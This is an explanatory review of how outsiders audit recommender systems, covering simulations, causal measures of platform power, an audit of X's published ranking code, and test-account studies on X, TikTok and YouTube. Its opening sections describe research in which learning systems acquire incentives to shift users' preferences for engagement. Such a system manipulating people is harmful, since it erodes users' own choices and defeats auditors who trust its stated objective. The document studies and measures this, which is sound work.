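With ordinary training, the programs almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their learning settings. In large populations, the programs then often cooperated, although the reward was the same. One reason is that programs that happened to cooperate had better scores when the training method chose which ones to copy.

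Q-learning, a different learning method, produced cooperation without a population. In three of five runs the program cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so cooperating tended to coincide with a good reward. An auditor who reads in the code that a system ignores future rewards therefore can't be sure it will behave that way.

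Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. The simulated users became more interested in whatever topic appeared at the top, and visited more or less often depending on how well the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused more change than ordinary training once accuracy passed 60 per cent, and less below that.

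The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner between separate copies of its environment, so that another learner would inherit the benefits of any change it had caused. This mostly worked in the game but not for the news recommender. Since the researchers programmed the users to change with exposure, the simulation is evidence about training methods but doesn't show how much real readers change.

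### Forecasting shifts in preferences

Before releasing a new recommender, a platform could also try to forecast how it would change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this from records of what users saw and chose.

One study first trained a transformer to estimate a user's current preferences from past choices, assuming a known formula for how preferences lead to choices. It then simulated the future one step at a time. At each step, the new recommender offers a list, the simulated user picks an item, and the program adds that choice to the history and estimates the user's preferences again. Repeating this for many users gives a forecast of how their preferences would change under the new recommender.

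Deciding which changes are unwelcome is harder, because people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues used two reference points: the preferences users started with, and those they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. They treated the second as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then calculated how much users would have valued their chosen items under those reference preferences.

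They tested the idea on artificial users, whose true preferences they knew. Users with some preferences chose more predictably than others, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. The table compares a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with two that planned ahead. One of those two was also rewarded during training for keeping users close to the reference preferences.

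| Recommender | Engagement | Value under starting preferences | Value under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, but users ended up choosing items that would have had no value to them under their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this. The researchers describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, which seems generous for a fall of about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement pushed preferences in the same direction as the long-term one, though less strongly, so a system can shift people's tastes even without planning ahead.

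These scores rely on the true rules governing the artificial users, which a real platform would not have. When the researchers used their learned model of the users instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised recommender's estimated total across the three measures was 8.91, compared with a true total of 6.33. This overestimate favoured the recommender that changed users most, which would matter if a regulator set a pass mark.

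Carroll and colleagues adapted the behaviour of their artificial users from an economic theory in which people partly choose preferences that are convenient to have, and they acknowledge that real people are more complicated. They also designed the setting so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate.

The fitness example creates a further problem for this approach. A user model with fixed tastes and one with changeable tastes would fit that log equally well but give opposite forecasts. The researchers hope that data from many different past recommenders will make forecasts more reliable. It should help if the platform changed what it showed people for reasons unrelated to their tastes, because the log would then contain something close to an experiment.

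### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt and colleagues start from a platform's ability to change people, whether or not it has any wish to. Their measure, performative power, is:

P = sup (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is some data about user u under the current algorithm, such as hours spent watching a type of video, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm made change f. dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. The sum runs over all n users, and "sup" takes the largest result (strictly, the least upper bound) over all changes the firm could make.

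Performative power also compares potential outcomes, but it differs from an average effect in two ways. Distances are never negative, so opposite changes don't cancel out. If a new ranking made half of all users watch two hours more and the other half two hours less, the average effect would be zero, but performative power would be at least two hours. The measure also covers changes that the firm could make but hasn't. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that investigators can use it to judge whether a platform could plausibly cause some change or to measure the effect of an actual change.

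The effect of any one possible change gives a lower bound on P, so an investigator doesn't need to test them all. Nor does the investigator need to know the firm's objective or whether the firm achieves it. For example, Hardt and colleagues took an earlier estimate that an advertisement gains 0.0048 clicks per showing when it appears in the first slot of a search page instead of the second, which is 21 per cent of the second slot's average click rate. This implies that P, measured in clicks, is at least 0.0048, provided that the advertisements one person sees don't affect what another person clicks.

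A firm can train its model on past data as if people were fixed, or it can choose the model that works best once people have reacted to it. Hardt and colleagues prove that the second approach reduces the firm's loss by at most 4LP, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change, and P measures how far the firm can move people. If P is close to zero, the firm has little to gain from steering people, whatever objective an auditor finds in its code. The objective can suggest which way a firm would profit from moving people, but an auditor has to measure how far the firm can move them.

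Mendler-Dünner and colleagues made such a measurement for online search. Their case study was the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping service in search results. They built a browser extension called Powermeter, which hides a results page and rearranges it at random before displaying it. This takes about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice. The extension also stores the arrangement it used for each query, so reloading the page does not reveal the change.

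Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to Google's original top result fell from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving that result down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, but Google's original top result did better in that position than its replacements did, so both relevance and position mattered. An ordinary log would contain only the 43 per cent, with no way to tell how much of it came from relevance and how much from position.

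Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also looked at searches where Google displayed a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total. On these pages, advertisements, boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent.

The researchers recruited people they had contacted personally, so the volunteers may not be typical, although the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the UK for a two-place move. A more important limit for recommender systems is that the experiment can't detect habits that form gradually. It chooses a new arrangement at random for each query, which works only if one altered search doesn't affect how a person behaves in the next. It also measures clicks, and people who clicked on a different page were not necessarily worse off. Hardt and colleagues likewise treat harm as a separate question from power, one that needs further argument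 about what the change means for users.

### Simulating exposure and engagement separately

A browser extension can rearrange one person's screen but can't switch a whole country to a different feed. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated such a switch using data from Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. They modelled how regularly active users retweeted politicians, parties and news outlets, which they called leaders. For each user and leader, the expected number of retweets in a month is:

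retweets = ν × q × p

The first term, ν, is the number of posts the user sees, q is the proportion that come from that leader, and p is the probability that the user retweets one of the leader's posts after seeing it. If a user sees 200 posts, 10 per cent of them from a certain newspaper, and has a 5 per cent chance of retweeting each of the newspaper's posts, the expected number of retweets is one. Five parameters control exposure (ν and q) and a sixth controls engagement (p). The researchers fitted all six separately for each month, using the previous month's retweets and the number of posts that each leader published.

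In 54 of 55 months, the fitted model described retweets better than the assumption that everyone would repeat the previous month's behaviour. The exception was March 2020, when the Covid-19 outbreak disrupted Italy.

The researchers then changed one part of the model at a time. To simulate a chronological feed without changing p, they showed each user only leaders the user had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how much those leaders posted. They also simulated two measures against misinformation that change p: "prebunking" videos, which teach people to recognise manipulation, and prompts to think about accuracy. Finally, they designed their own ranking, which gave less weight to similar users' tastes and to how often leaders posted.

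The table gives the average change when everyone receives the measure. Diversity is the fraction of leaders among whom a user effectively divides their attention. Segregation, measured by a network statistic called modularity, is higher when leaders' audiences form separate clusters.

| Measure | Retweets per user | Diversity | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebunking videos | −1.6 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
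| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | about 0 |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Researchers' own ranking | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

The chronological feed reduced segregation in every simulation when all users had it, and in 86 per cent of simulations when only a tenth did. Field experiments that compare individuals' attitudes can't detect such a change, because segregation is a property of the whole network.

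Pisani and colleagues conclude that, for the measures they studied, changing what people see affects the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat uneven. The two measures against misinformation applied only to untrustworthy sources (99 of the 583 leaders in the full dataset), while the changes to the feed applied to all leaders.

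A greater difficulty is that the data include retweets but not what anyone saw. One retweet could come from 20 views, each with a 5 per cent chance of a retweet, or from 5 views, each with a 20 per cent chance. The researchers had to assume formulas linking both views and retweet probabilities to past retweets, and different formulas could explain the same retweets with a different mix of views and probabilities. They could check the split against records of actual views, but only the platform has those.

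The simulation also assumes that what leaders post stays the same, that effects don't carry over from one month to the next, and that users never start retweeting someone new. It therefore estimates how existing attention would be immediately rearranged. In a field experiment on X that Pisani and colleagues cite, people who began following activist accounts while using the algorithmic feed kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. The simulation would miss this lasting change.

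## What does published source code reveal?

Source code shows how a recommender's parts fit together, which auditors otherwise have to infer from its feeds. Few auditors have had access to any. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, a study of news apps, inspected source code. They chose X for their own code audit. No other major social network has published elements of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

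### The releases from 2023 to 2026

| Release | Main additions | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the feed's code, with ranking weights in a companion repository | Trained models, user data |
| September 2025 | A rebuilt feed pipeline and labels from Grok, a language model | Trained models, values of the weights |
| January 2026 | A rewritten system in a new repository, with example code for the model | Values of the weights |
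| May 2026 | A small trained model that outsiders can run, content classifiers, advertising code | Values of the weights |
| August 2026 | Values of the weights, visibility filters, the code that trains the production model | User data |

Elon Musk, X's owner, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the new code within a week and every four weeks after that, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X published it on 20 January, but X's own notes date the next update to 15 May. In July, Musk promised to publish the whole codebase. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, pointed out that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Slashdot reported that the August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger.

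X has since published frequent changes. It altered the "not interested" weight four times between August and early December, according to Mick, so an audit that relies on exact weights can be out of date within weeks.

The 2023 weights are still quoted, often incorrectly. Twitter replaced the first set after releasing the code, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* copied the new parameters by name: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 12 for a click through to a profile, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. A reply was therefore worth 27 likes or 13.5 retweets, and one that the author engaged with was worth 150 likes or 75 retweets. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* gave the two figures as 27 retweets and 75 retweets, but the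 27 should be likes. By August 2026 an ordinary reply was worth 10 likes.

*Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a collection of early reactions, includes the claim that a like boosts a post 30-fold, a retweet 20-fold and a reply not at all, which contradicts the file of ranking weights. A large recommender scores posts at several stages, so a number from one file means little until the reader knows which stage uses it.

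### Tracing the feed backwards

Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2023 repository as it stood after the September 2025 update. They did not examine the 2026 rewrite, because they had started before it appeared and X's help pages still referred to the older code. None of their findings can be assumed to apply to the present system.

The older repository has about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. Reading all of it would take far too long and would still miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer instead began by listing the components that X had publicly described as live or new. They then did what they call a backwards walk, starting from the code that assembles the finished timeline and tracing each decision back to whatever produced it. When a trail led to something the release did not contain, they recorded it as a dead end. They used Anthropic's Claude models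 to trace references between files and checked every claim against the archived code themselves.

The study checked each piece of code for reachability, meaning whether the published feed calls it. It set aside the unreachable code and sorted the rest into four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an author's reputation to between 0 and 100 |
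| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in production | The reduction for posts by accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III, interface only | A call to an outside service and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels for each post |
| IV, opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

Their worked example is a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark, which the system considers showing to someone who does not follow that user. The reply must first come from one of about 35 sources of posts by accounts the viewer does not follow. The code shows how the system merges these sources, but settings outside the release determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies (Class II), and several sources query outside indexes (Class III). Fixed rules then remove the reply if it is over 48 hours old, a duplicate or already seen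 by the viewer (Class I).

Next, the system fetches the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the reply matches the viewer's interests and, if that layer is on, Grok's labels. All three come from outside services (Class III). Outside services also supply the predictions of the ranking model, Navi, which estimates the probability of each of 15 kinds of engagement. The code multiplies these probabilities by weights whose values X sets elsewhere (Class II).

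The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. A weighted sum of 0.40 would become 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.225, so an original post from a followed account with a sum of 0.30 would rank above the reply. An auditor can calculate this from the published defaults but can't tell whether X uses them, since production settings may override both factors.

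Four filters can still remove the reply if Grok has labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the system merges the remaining posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts. The code fixes the positions of these modules (Class I), but one of them, a video carousel, comes from a product missing from the release (Class IV).

### Missing pieces and unused code

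The audit found 13 dead ends in the code that the feed uses. Ten are in the two least inspectable classes.

| Part of the system | Missing pieces | Questions an auditor cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The Navi model; the Phoenix model, then an alternative that was off by default; interest-similarity scores; settings for reputation scores | How does the system predict engagement, and how much does a checkmark matter? |
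| Grok labels | The prompts and model; the definitions of the labels; the identities of the topic categories | What makes a post "spam" or "low quality"? |
| Selected content and accounts | The source of the evergreen table; the index of evergreen videos; the source of the other, non-blue verification marks; the video product | Who or what chooses the content that gets extra distribution? |
| Production settings | The values of 30 ranking weights; the switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen posts and logging | Which behaviour does the system reward, and which parts are running? |

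The 30 weights are in the code, but each has a default of zero. With those defaults, every post's weighted sum would be zero and the model would not affect the order, so X must have replaced at least some of them in production. The code also gives the range allowed for each weight. For 22 of the 30, that range is −10,000 to 10,000, so for most actions the code does not even show whether X rewarded or penalised them.

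Another 36 apparent dead ends were references to settings that the release never defines. All of them sat in leftover code from 2023 that the rebuilt feed no longer called, and Bekavac and Mayer found every one defined in the July 2023 version. Among them were 17 old ranking weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't check whether the feed still called this code could have accused X of suppressing competitors based on abandoned code.

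The check covers only the connections in the published code. X may run different code, and outsiders can't confirm whether it does. They also can't see how often a mechanism takes effect or what difference it makes to anyone's feed.

### What readers of the code did establish

Code is good evidence that a mechanism exists, and a repository's history can show when it was added and removed. The best example is the boost for paying accounts. In March 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2023 releases also let these posts reach viewers who didn't follow the author, without the usual requirement that someone in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed the author. In July 2023 the code gave smaller boosts, of 1.1 and 1.3, to creators eligible to sell subscriptions. By September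 2025 all of these boosts had either disappeared or remained only in code that the feed no longer called.

The link between payment and reach had become harder to see, but it may not have disappeared. The ranking model still received the author's checkmark status as an input and could have learned to use it to raise or lower a post's score, or to ignore it. An auditor with access to the model could test this by scoring the same posts with and without the checkmark. Checkmark status may still affect ranking in the rewritten system. X's May 2026 documentation lists verification status among the details that the software fetches for each post, but not among the inputs it describes for the ranking model.

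The EU fined X partly for the design of its paid checkmark, though the fine did not concern ranking. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues that posts boosted by a subscription may also be legally required to carry an advertising label.

Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok could label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics, and they found no filter, ranking factor or model input that used it. If a certain logging setting is on, the system records how many posts of each kind it served to each viewer, but the release does not show what X does with those records. A label is evidence of special treatment only if code uses it to change a score. Readers in 2023 had drawn a stronger conclusion from the names of labels such as "author_is_elon", which one of them took as proof of special treatment.

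The August 2026 release answers some practical questions about the current system. Antipov reports that, according to X's comments in the code, a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed. Many users believe that a group can sink a post by reporting it en masse, but reports from people who followed a link from a group chat should not have the same effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still affect moderation or other systems outside the formula. It also describes a filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted above it, and a mechanism that can withhold a fixed percentage of posts (zero by default) from viewers for experiments.

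Careful readers of published code can disagree about what it does. Antipov describes a general rule that removes posts older than 48 hours, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that age limits differ by source and calls a single cutoff too broad a description.

### Labels written by a language model

X increasingly uses the language model Grok to judge posts. In the 2025 code, Grok supplies 13 pieces of information about each post, including whether it is spam or violent and how much it resembles "slop". The filters that act on these labels are easy to read, but they only remove posts that have a given label. The criteria for assigning the labels are inside Grok and its prompt.

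The name of a list or rule is a poor guide to the criteria behind it. Bekavac and Mayer cite Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which reports that certain blocked web addresses are on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the sites of *The New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Twitter's 2023 release included code for an abuse classifier, a network trained to sort posts into eight published categories. Once trained, such a classifier is a fixed function, so an auditor who had its learned parameters would know how to test it. Submitting the same post twice would give the same score, and changing one word at a time would show where the score crosses the threshold. But Twitter withheld the parameters, the training data and some of the inputs, so this classifier was hardly open either.

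A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose Grok would label a certain post as spam in 30 per cent of runs. X runs Grok once and stores the answer, which then applies to everyone who might see the post. An auditor who runs it again has only a 58 per cent chance (0.3² + 0.7²) of getting the same answer. Rerunning the model therefore could not prove that X had tampered with the label or that the label was sound. The auditor would need the stored labels as well as the prompt and the model.

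Bekavac and Mayer regard this as inherent in language models, which is slightly too strong. If X turned off random sampling and archived each version of the model, an auditor could usually reproduce a label. With the prompt and model, an auditor could also run each post many times and compare how often Grok labels similar posts from different political sides. To judge whether a label was correct, the auditor would also need X's definitions of categories such as "slop", which the release does not include.

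A post's labels can affect its ranking more than the published weights do. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and Grok's spam check assigns them. According to X's description, which Mick quotes, the ranking leaves out the predicted replies of a post with the reply label. If a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's post and a 3 per cent chance of replying to it, that month's weights of 0.708 for a like and 20 for a reply between mutual followers give the post a score of 0.07 + 0.60 = 0.67. With the label, it scores 0.07. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active, because the last switch is missing from the public code, but guessed that it was.

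Other platforms may soon pose the same problem for auditors. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was working on merging language models with the systems that recommend content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

### Reasons to publish and to withhold

When Twitter released its code in 2023, Musk wrote that any interested person would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Nobody could do this with the older repository, because the model was missing and 30 weights were zero. The 2026 releases come closer, since an outsider can now run the scoring code with real weights. Outsiders still lack the records of real users from which the production model makes its predictions.

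*X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X described a different aim in August 2026. It wanted people to find out for themselves whether the platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see certain posts. A new tool called Under the Hood partly serves the first purpose by giving users who post regularly a file that counts the labels on their account and posts over the past month. X at first offered it only to a random group of accounts at least a year old. Fairness is harder to judge from the file, because it contains one user's totals and nothing to compare them with. The file also does not explain why a particular post appeared in that user's feed.

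In January 2026 X had left the weights out of the code for security reasons. Bekavac and Mayer accept that platforms have some reasons for secrecy. Competitors could copy a ranking formula, and organised groups that knew the exact moderation thresholds could stay just below them. The August release, seven months later, suggests that X either overestimated the danger or later decided it was worth accepting.

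Later events offer weak evidence on both sides. Mick's analyses of the code also serve as advice on gaining reach, and by November X was building labels to stop rewarding posts that fish for replies. But people were writing such posts long before they knew the weights, so the timing does not show that publication made the problem worse. Publication may even have helped X's critics, who could cite a number when they complained that the system overvalued angry replies.

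Researchers had criticised the January release for omitting what they needed. Engadget reported their view that it did not offer useful transparency to anyone trying to understand X in 2026. It also reported Musk's defence that "at least you can see us struggle to make it better". Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that the code would settle accusations of political favouritism, partly because Grok's role in choosing posts was unclear. The August release addresses the complaint about missing weights but not the complaint about missing data. The complaint about data goes back to 2023, when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter had dismissed its algorithmic transparency team and almost completely closed the interface through which researchers collected posts.

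Bekavac and Mayer ask for four things that would make a release easier to audit: Grok's prompts with accuracy figures for each label, the settings for each experimental group, a list of which code the product actually uses, and version numbers that match what is running. They also suggest that vetted researchers could use the list of dead ends to write precise requests for data under the DSA. The DSA does not mention source code by name, but its provision on research access does not exclude it.

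### Using the code to study misinformation

False claims about who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024 spread widely on X before anti-immigrant riots broke out in England. Amnesty International's *X's recommender system and the 2024 racist riots* (2025) examined the platform's role using the source code published in 2023. It argued that the ranking rewarded engagement without assessing a post's potential for harm.

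The code makes this a plausible account of how false posts could have gained reach, because a high weight on replies favours posts that people argue about, whether or not they are true. It is weaker evidence of what happened that summer. The public repository received substantive updates only in July 2023 and September 2025, so no release describes the system as it was during the riots. Even the exact code from that week would not show how many people saw the false claims because of the ranking, or how many of them would have rioted anyway.

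Bekavac and Mayer propose combining the two kinds of evidence. An observational study by Giulio Corsi found that Twitter's algorithm amplified posts with links to unreliable sources, but such a study can't show which component was responsible. Investigators can use the code to identify possible causes, such as the sources of candidate posts, the ranking weights or the boost for paying accounts. If a platform then switched each of these off for a random group of users, it could measure how much each one contributed. The results would also matter for legal responsibility, since laws in the United States and the EU protect platforms from some liability for what users post, and that protection may not extend to the platform's own design choices.

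### Private inspection at TikTok

A company can also show its code to a chosen inspector instead of the public. The joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026 announced that it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on US users' data and keep it in a cloud run by the software company Oracle. It also named Oracle as the security partner that would help it continually review the source code.

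Unlike readers of X's repository, an inspector in this position could look up the production settings and compare the code it has reviewed with the software on its own servers. But the public has to trust the inspector's word, and Oracle owns 15 per cent of the venture it inspects. The arrangement also grew out of American fears that China could use the app to spy on users or manipulate what they see. A reviewer could confirm that nobody had tampered with the code without learning how the algorithm affects users.

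## What can outsiders learn from what the system shows?

Published code describes the parts of a recommender but doesn't show what appears in users' feeds. Researchers can collect feeds without the platform's help by running their own accounts, asking users for their records, or installing a program in volunteers' browsers. All these methods measure what users are shown but not how it affects them.

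### Amplification depends on the baseline

Audits of exposure often report amplification, which is how much more often a kind of post appears in the algorithmic feed than it would under some baseline:

amplification = (share in the algorithmic feed ÷ share under the baseline − 1) × 100%

A result of zero means the shares are equal, and a negative result means the algorithmic feed contains less of that kind of post.

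Suppose a woman follows ten accounts. One is a newspaper that posts 11 times a day, and the other nine each post once. A chronological feed would show her 20 posts a day, 11 of them from the newspaper. Her algorithmic feed also shows 20, but only five are from the newspaper.

| Baseline | Newspaper's share under the baseline | Amplification of the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 55% | −55% |
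| Equal space for each account she follows | 10% | +150% |
| Posts she says she wants, if 5 in 20 are from the newspaper | 25% | 0% |

Depending on the baseline, correct calculations could support either a newspaper's complaint that a feed suppresses it or its rivals' complaint that the feed favours it. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most, so it is no more neutral than other baselines. It is popular with auditors mainly because several platforms offer one.

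### Test accounts

A researcher running a test account, also called a sock puppet, invents a persona with an age, a location and some interests. The researcher trains the account by searching for and watching posts that fit the persona, then records what the platform recommends. A second account, identical except for one detail, serves as the control.

Researchers who train test accounts need to check that the training worked, because following political accounts does not guarantee a political feed. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), a TikTok account that followed German political accounts got a feed that was about 10 per cent political. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts on matched pairs of left-wing and right-wing channels, then examined about 60 recommendations per account to see whether they reflected the intended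 leaning. An account's old activity can also affect the results of a new test, so *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a YouTube audit run from Kyrgyzstan, used each test account only once.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used paired accounts to check whether TikTok obeys the DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Each pair had one account with an age of 16 or 17 and one with an age of 20 or 21. Both had the same gender, a location in Germany, and the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. After a day of training, the accounts ran on TikTok for an hour a day for ten days in December 2025. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's interest, and the account played matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them.

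The accounts saw 7,095 videos, and a second model classified 1,346 of them as advertising. Most were promotional videos by influencers and brands, usually unlabelled. These fall outside the DSA's definition of advertising because nobody pays the platform to show them. For each account, the researchers calculated how many of these promotions matched its interest. They compared this with the share of promotions on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests.

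| Account | Promotions matching its interest | Baseline | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 92% | 6% | 86 |
| Beauty, adult | 64% | 4% | 60 |
| Fitness, minor | 89% | 5% | 84 |
| Fitness, adult | 92% | 25% | 67 |
| Gaming, minor | 93% | 0% | 93 |
| Gaming, adult | 88% | 1% | 87 |

For the advertisements TikTok sells, the difference was 10 to 16 points among adults. The researchers found no consistent profiling among minors and concluded that TikTok was complying with the ban. But the three minors saw only 28 of these advertisements in total, too few to rule out profiling, while the adults saw 515.

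The differences for promotional videos are far too large to be explained by labelling errors, though each row of the table describes a single account. TikTok clearly personalises promotional videos for minors, but it would take another comparison to show whether it personalises them more than ordinary videos. The accounts liked every matching video they saw, so their feeds would have filled with beauty or gaming videos anyway, including promotional ones. Each account also had only one interest, unlike real teenagers.

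### An election audit with two baselines

For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) had two X accounts follow 64 politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. Before the February vote, a program saved the first 35 posts in the accounts' feeds every half-hour for four weeks. The researchers compared each party's share of politicians' appearances in the For You feed with its share of politicians' posts. The last column below adds a second baseline, each party's share of the 64 accounts followed.

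| Party | Share of appearances | Share of posts | Share of accounts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 37.9% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 10.6% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| Greens | 5.2% | 23.3% | 12.5% |
| SPD (centre left) | 1.0% | 12.5% | 14.1% |

The AfD appeared two and a half to three times as often as either baseline would predict, and the SPD far less often than either. The result for the BSW depends on the baseline. Its politicians appeared more than seven times as often as their few posts would predict, but almost exactly as often as their share of the followed accounts would. The researchers' conclusion that X favoured both ends of the political spectrum is therefore much better supported for the right than for the left.

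The reasons are harder to establish. AfD posts received more likes and reposts than other parties' posts, and they received roughly twice as many in January as in the month before Elon Musk publicly backed the party on 20 December. The researchers fitted a model that predicted a post's appearances from its engagement and its author's party. Party still helped predict appearances, but the model explained only 7 per cent of the variation, and 6 per cent when party was left out. The two accounts had nearly identical feeds, which suggests that the measurement is reliable but does not show how much feeds vary among real German users.

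### Accounts driven by language models

A scripted account that likes every tenth post, or every post with a certain hashtag, doesn't behave much like a person. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to make the choices. They wrote 14 personas using American census data and a survey-based classification of political types. For each post, the model took the persona and the post's text as input and chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

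The team ran 80 copies of each persona on X, 1,120 accounts in all, for 24 days from election day in November 2024. The accounts browsed the For You feed and the chronological Following feed and saw more than 200,000 posts. Twenty copies of each persona had a profile that matched the persona. Another 20 gave a different age, 20 had a name suggesting a different gender, and 20 connected from a different place. Because all 80 copies followed the same instructions, the team could attribute average differences between the groups to how X responded to the changed detail.

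For You amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts compared with the Following feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning personas. Changing a persona's age, gender or location made almost no difference on average. Within individual personas, the researchers found about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, so roughly half of them may be flukes.

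As Morosini and colleagues point out, For You also draws on posts from strangers, so their figures combine the effect of ranking with that of a larger pool of posts. They argue that any biases in GPT-4o cancel out when they compare copies of the same persona. That seems right for the tests of age, gender and location, but it doesn't support claims about what real conservatives see. If GPT-4o plays a conservative who likes more partisan posts than most conservatives do, X will learn to supply them. The researchers also instructed the model to take some action at least once every five posts, which may be more often than many people do.

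Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, used GPT-4.1 to run 68 TikTok accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. They trained most of the accounts on one side of an argument about vaccines, climate change, American politics or whether the Earth is flat, and used cooking as a neutral comparison. TikTok responded strongly to an interest in cooking or American politics, but tended to move accounts trained on vaccines or climate change towards neutral videos.

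The feeds drifted towards videos opposing the American right, whereas several earlier audits had found that TikTok pushed users towards the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the country may explain the reversal, but an update to the ranking or differences in method could explain it equally well. Nobody can determine afterwards which explanation is correct, but running the same accounts at regular intervals would at least separate changes on the platform from changes in the method.

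### Bots that copy a real person

An invented persona can't show how much of a real person's viewing is due to the recommender. Counting clicks on recommendations overestimates the recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and then clicks on a recommended hat, but who might have searched for a hat anyway.

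In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of users' choices from that of the recommender system. They took 125 viewing histories from a large American panel whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded. Of these, 32 belonged to people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 to people who watched far-right channels.

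For each history, four bots with their own accounts watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all of them. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed recommendations blindly. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored every video's partisanship by its channel and calculated:

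preference = partisanship of the person's path − partisanship of the blind bot's path

The gap was positive for all three blind bots, meaning that the person ended up with more partisan videos than the bots did. If the recommender pulled people towards extremes, the gap would have been negative. For the bot that played the top sidebar video, the fitted gap started at 0.029, on a scale where the standard deviation among videos is 0.08. It grew by about 0.003 with each far-right video in the first 60, so ten such videos roughly doubled it. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news.

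In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. When bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

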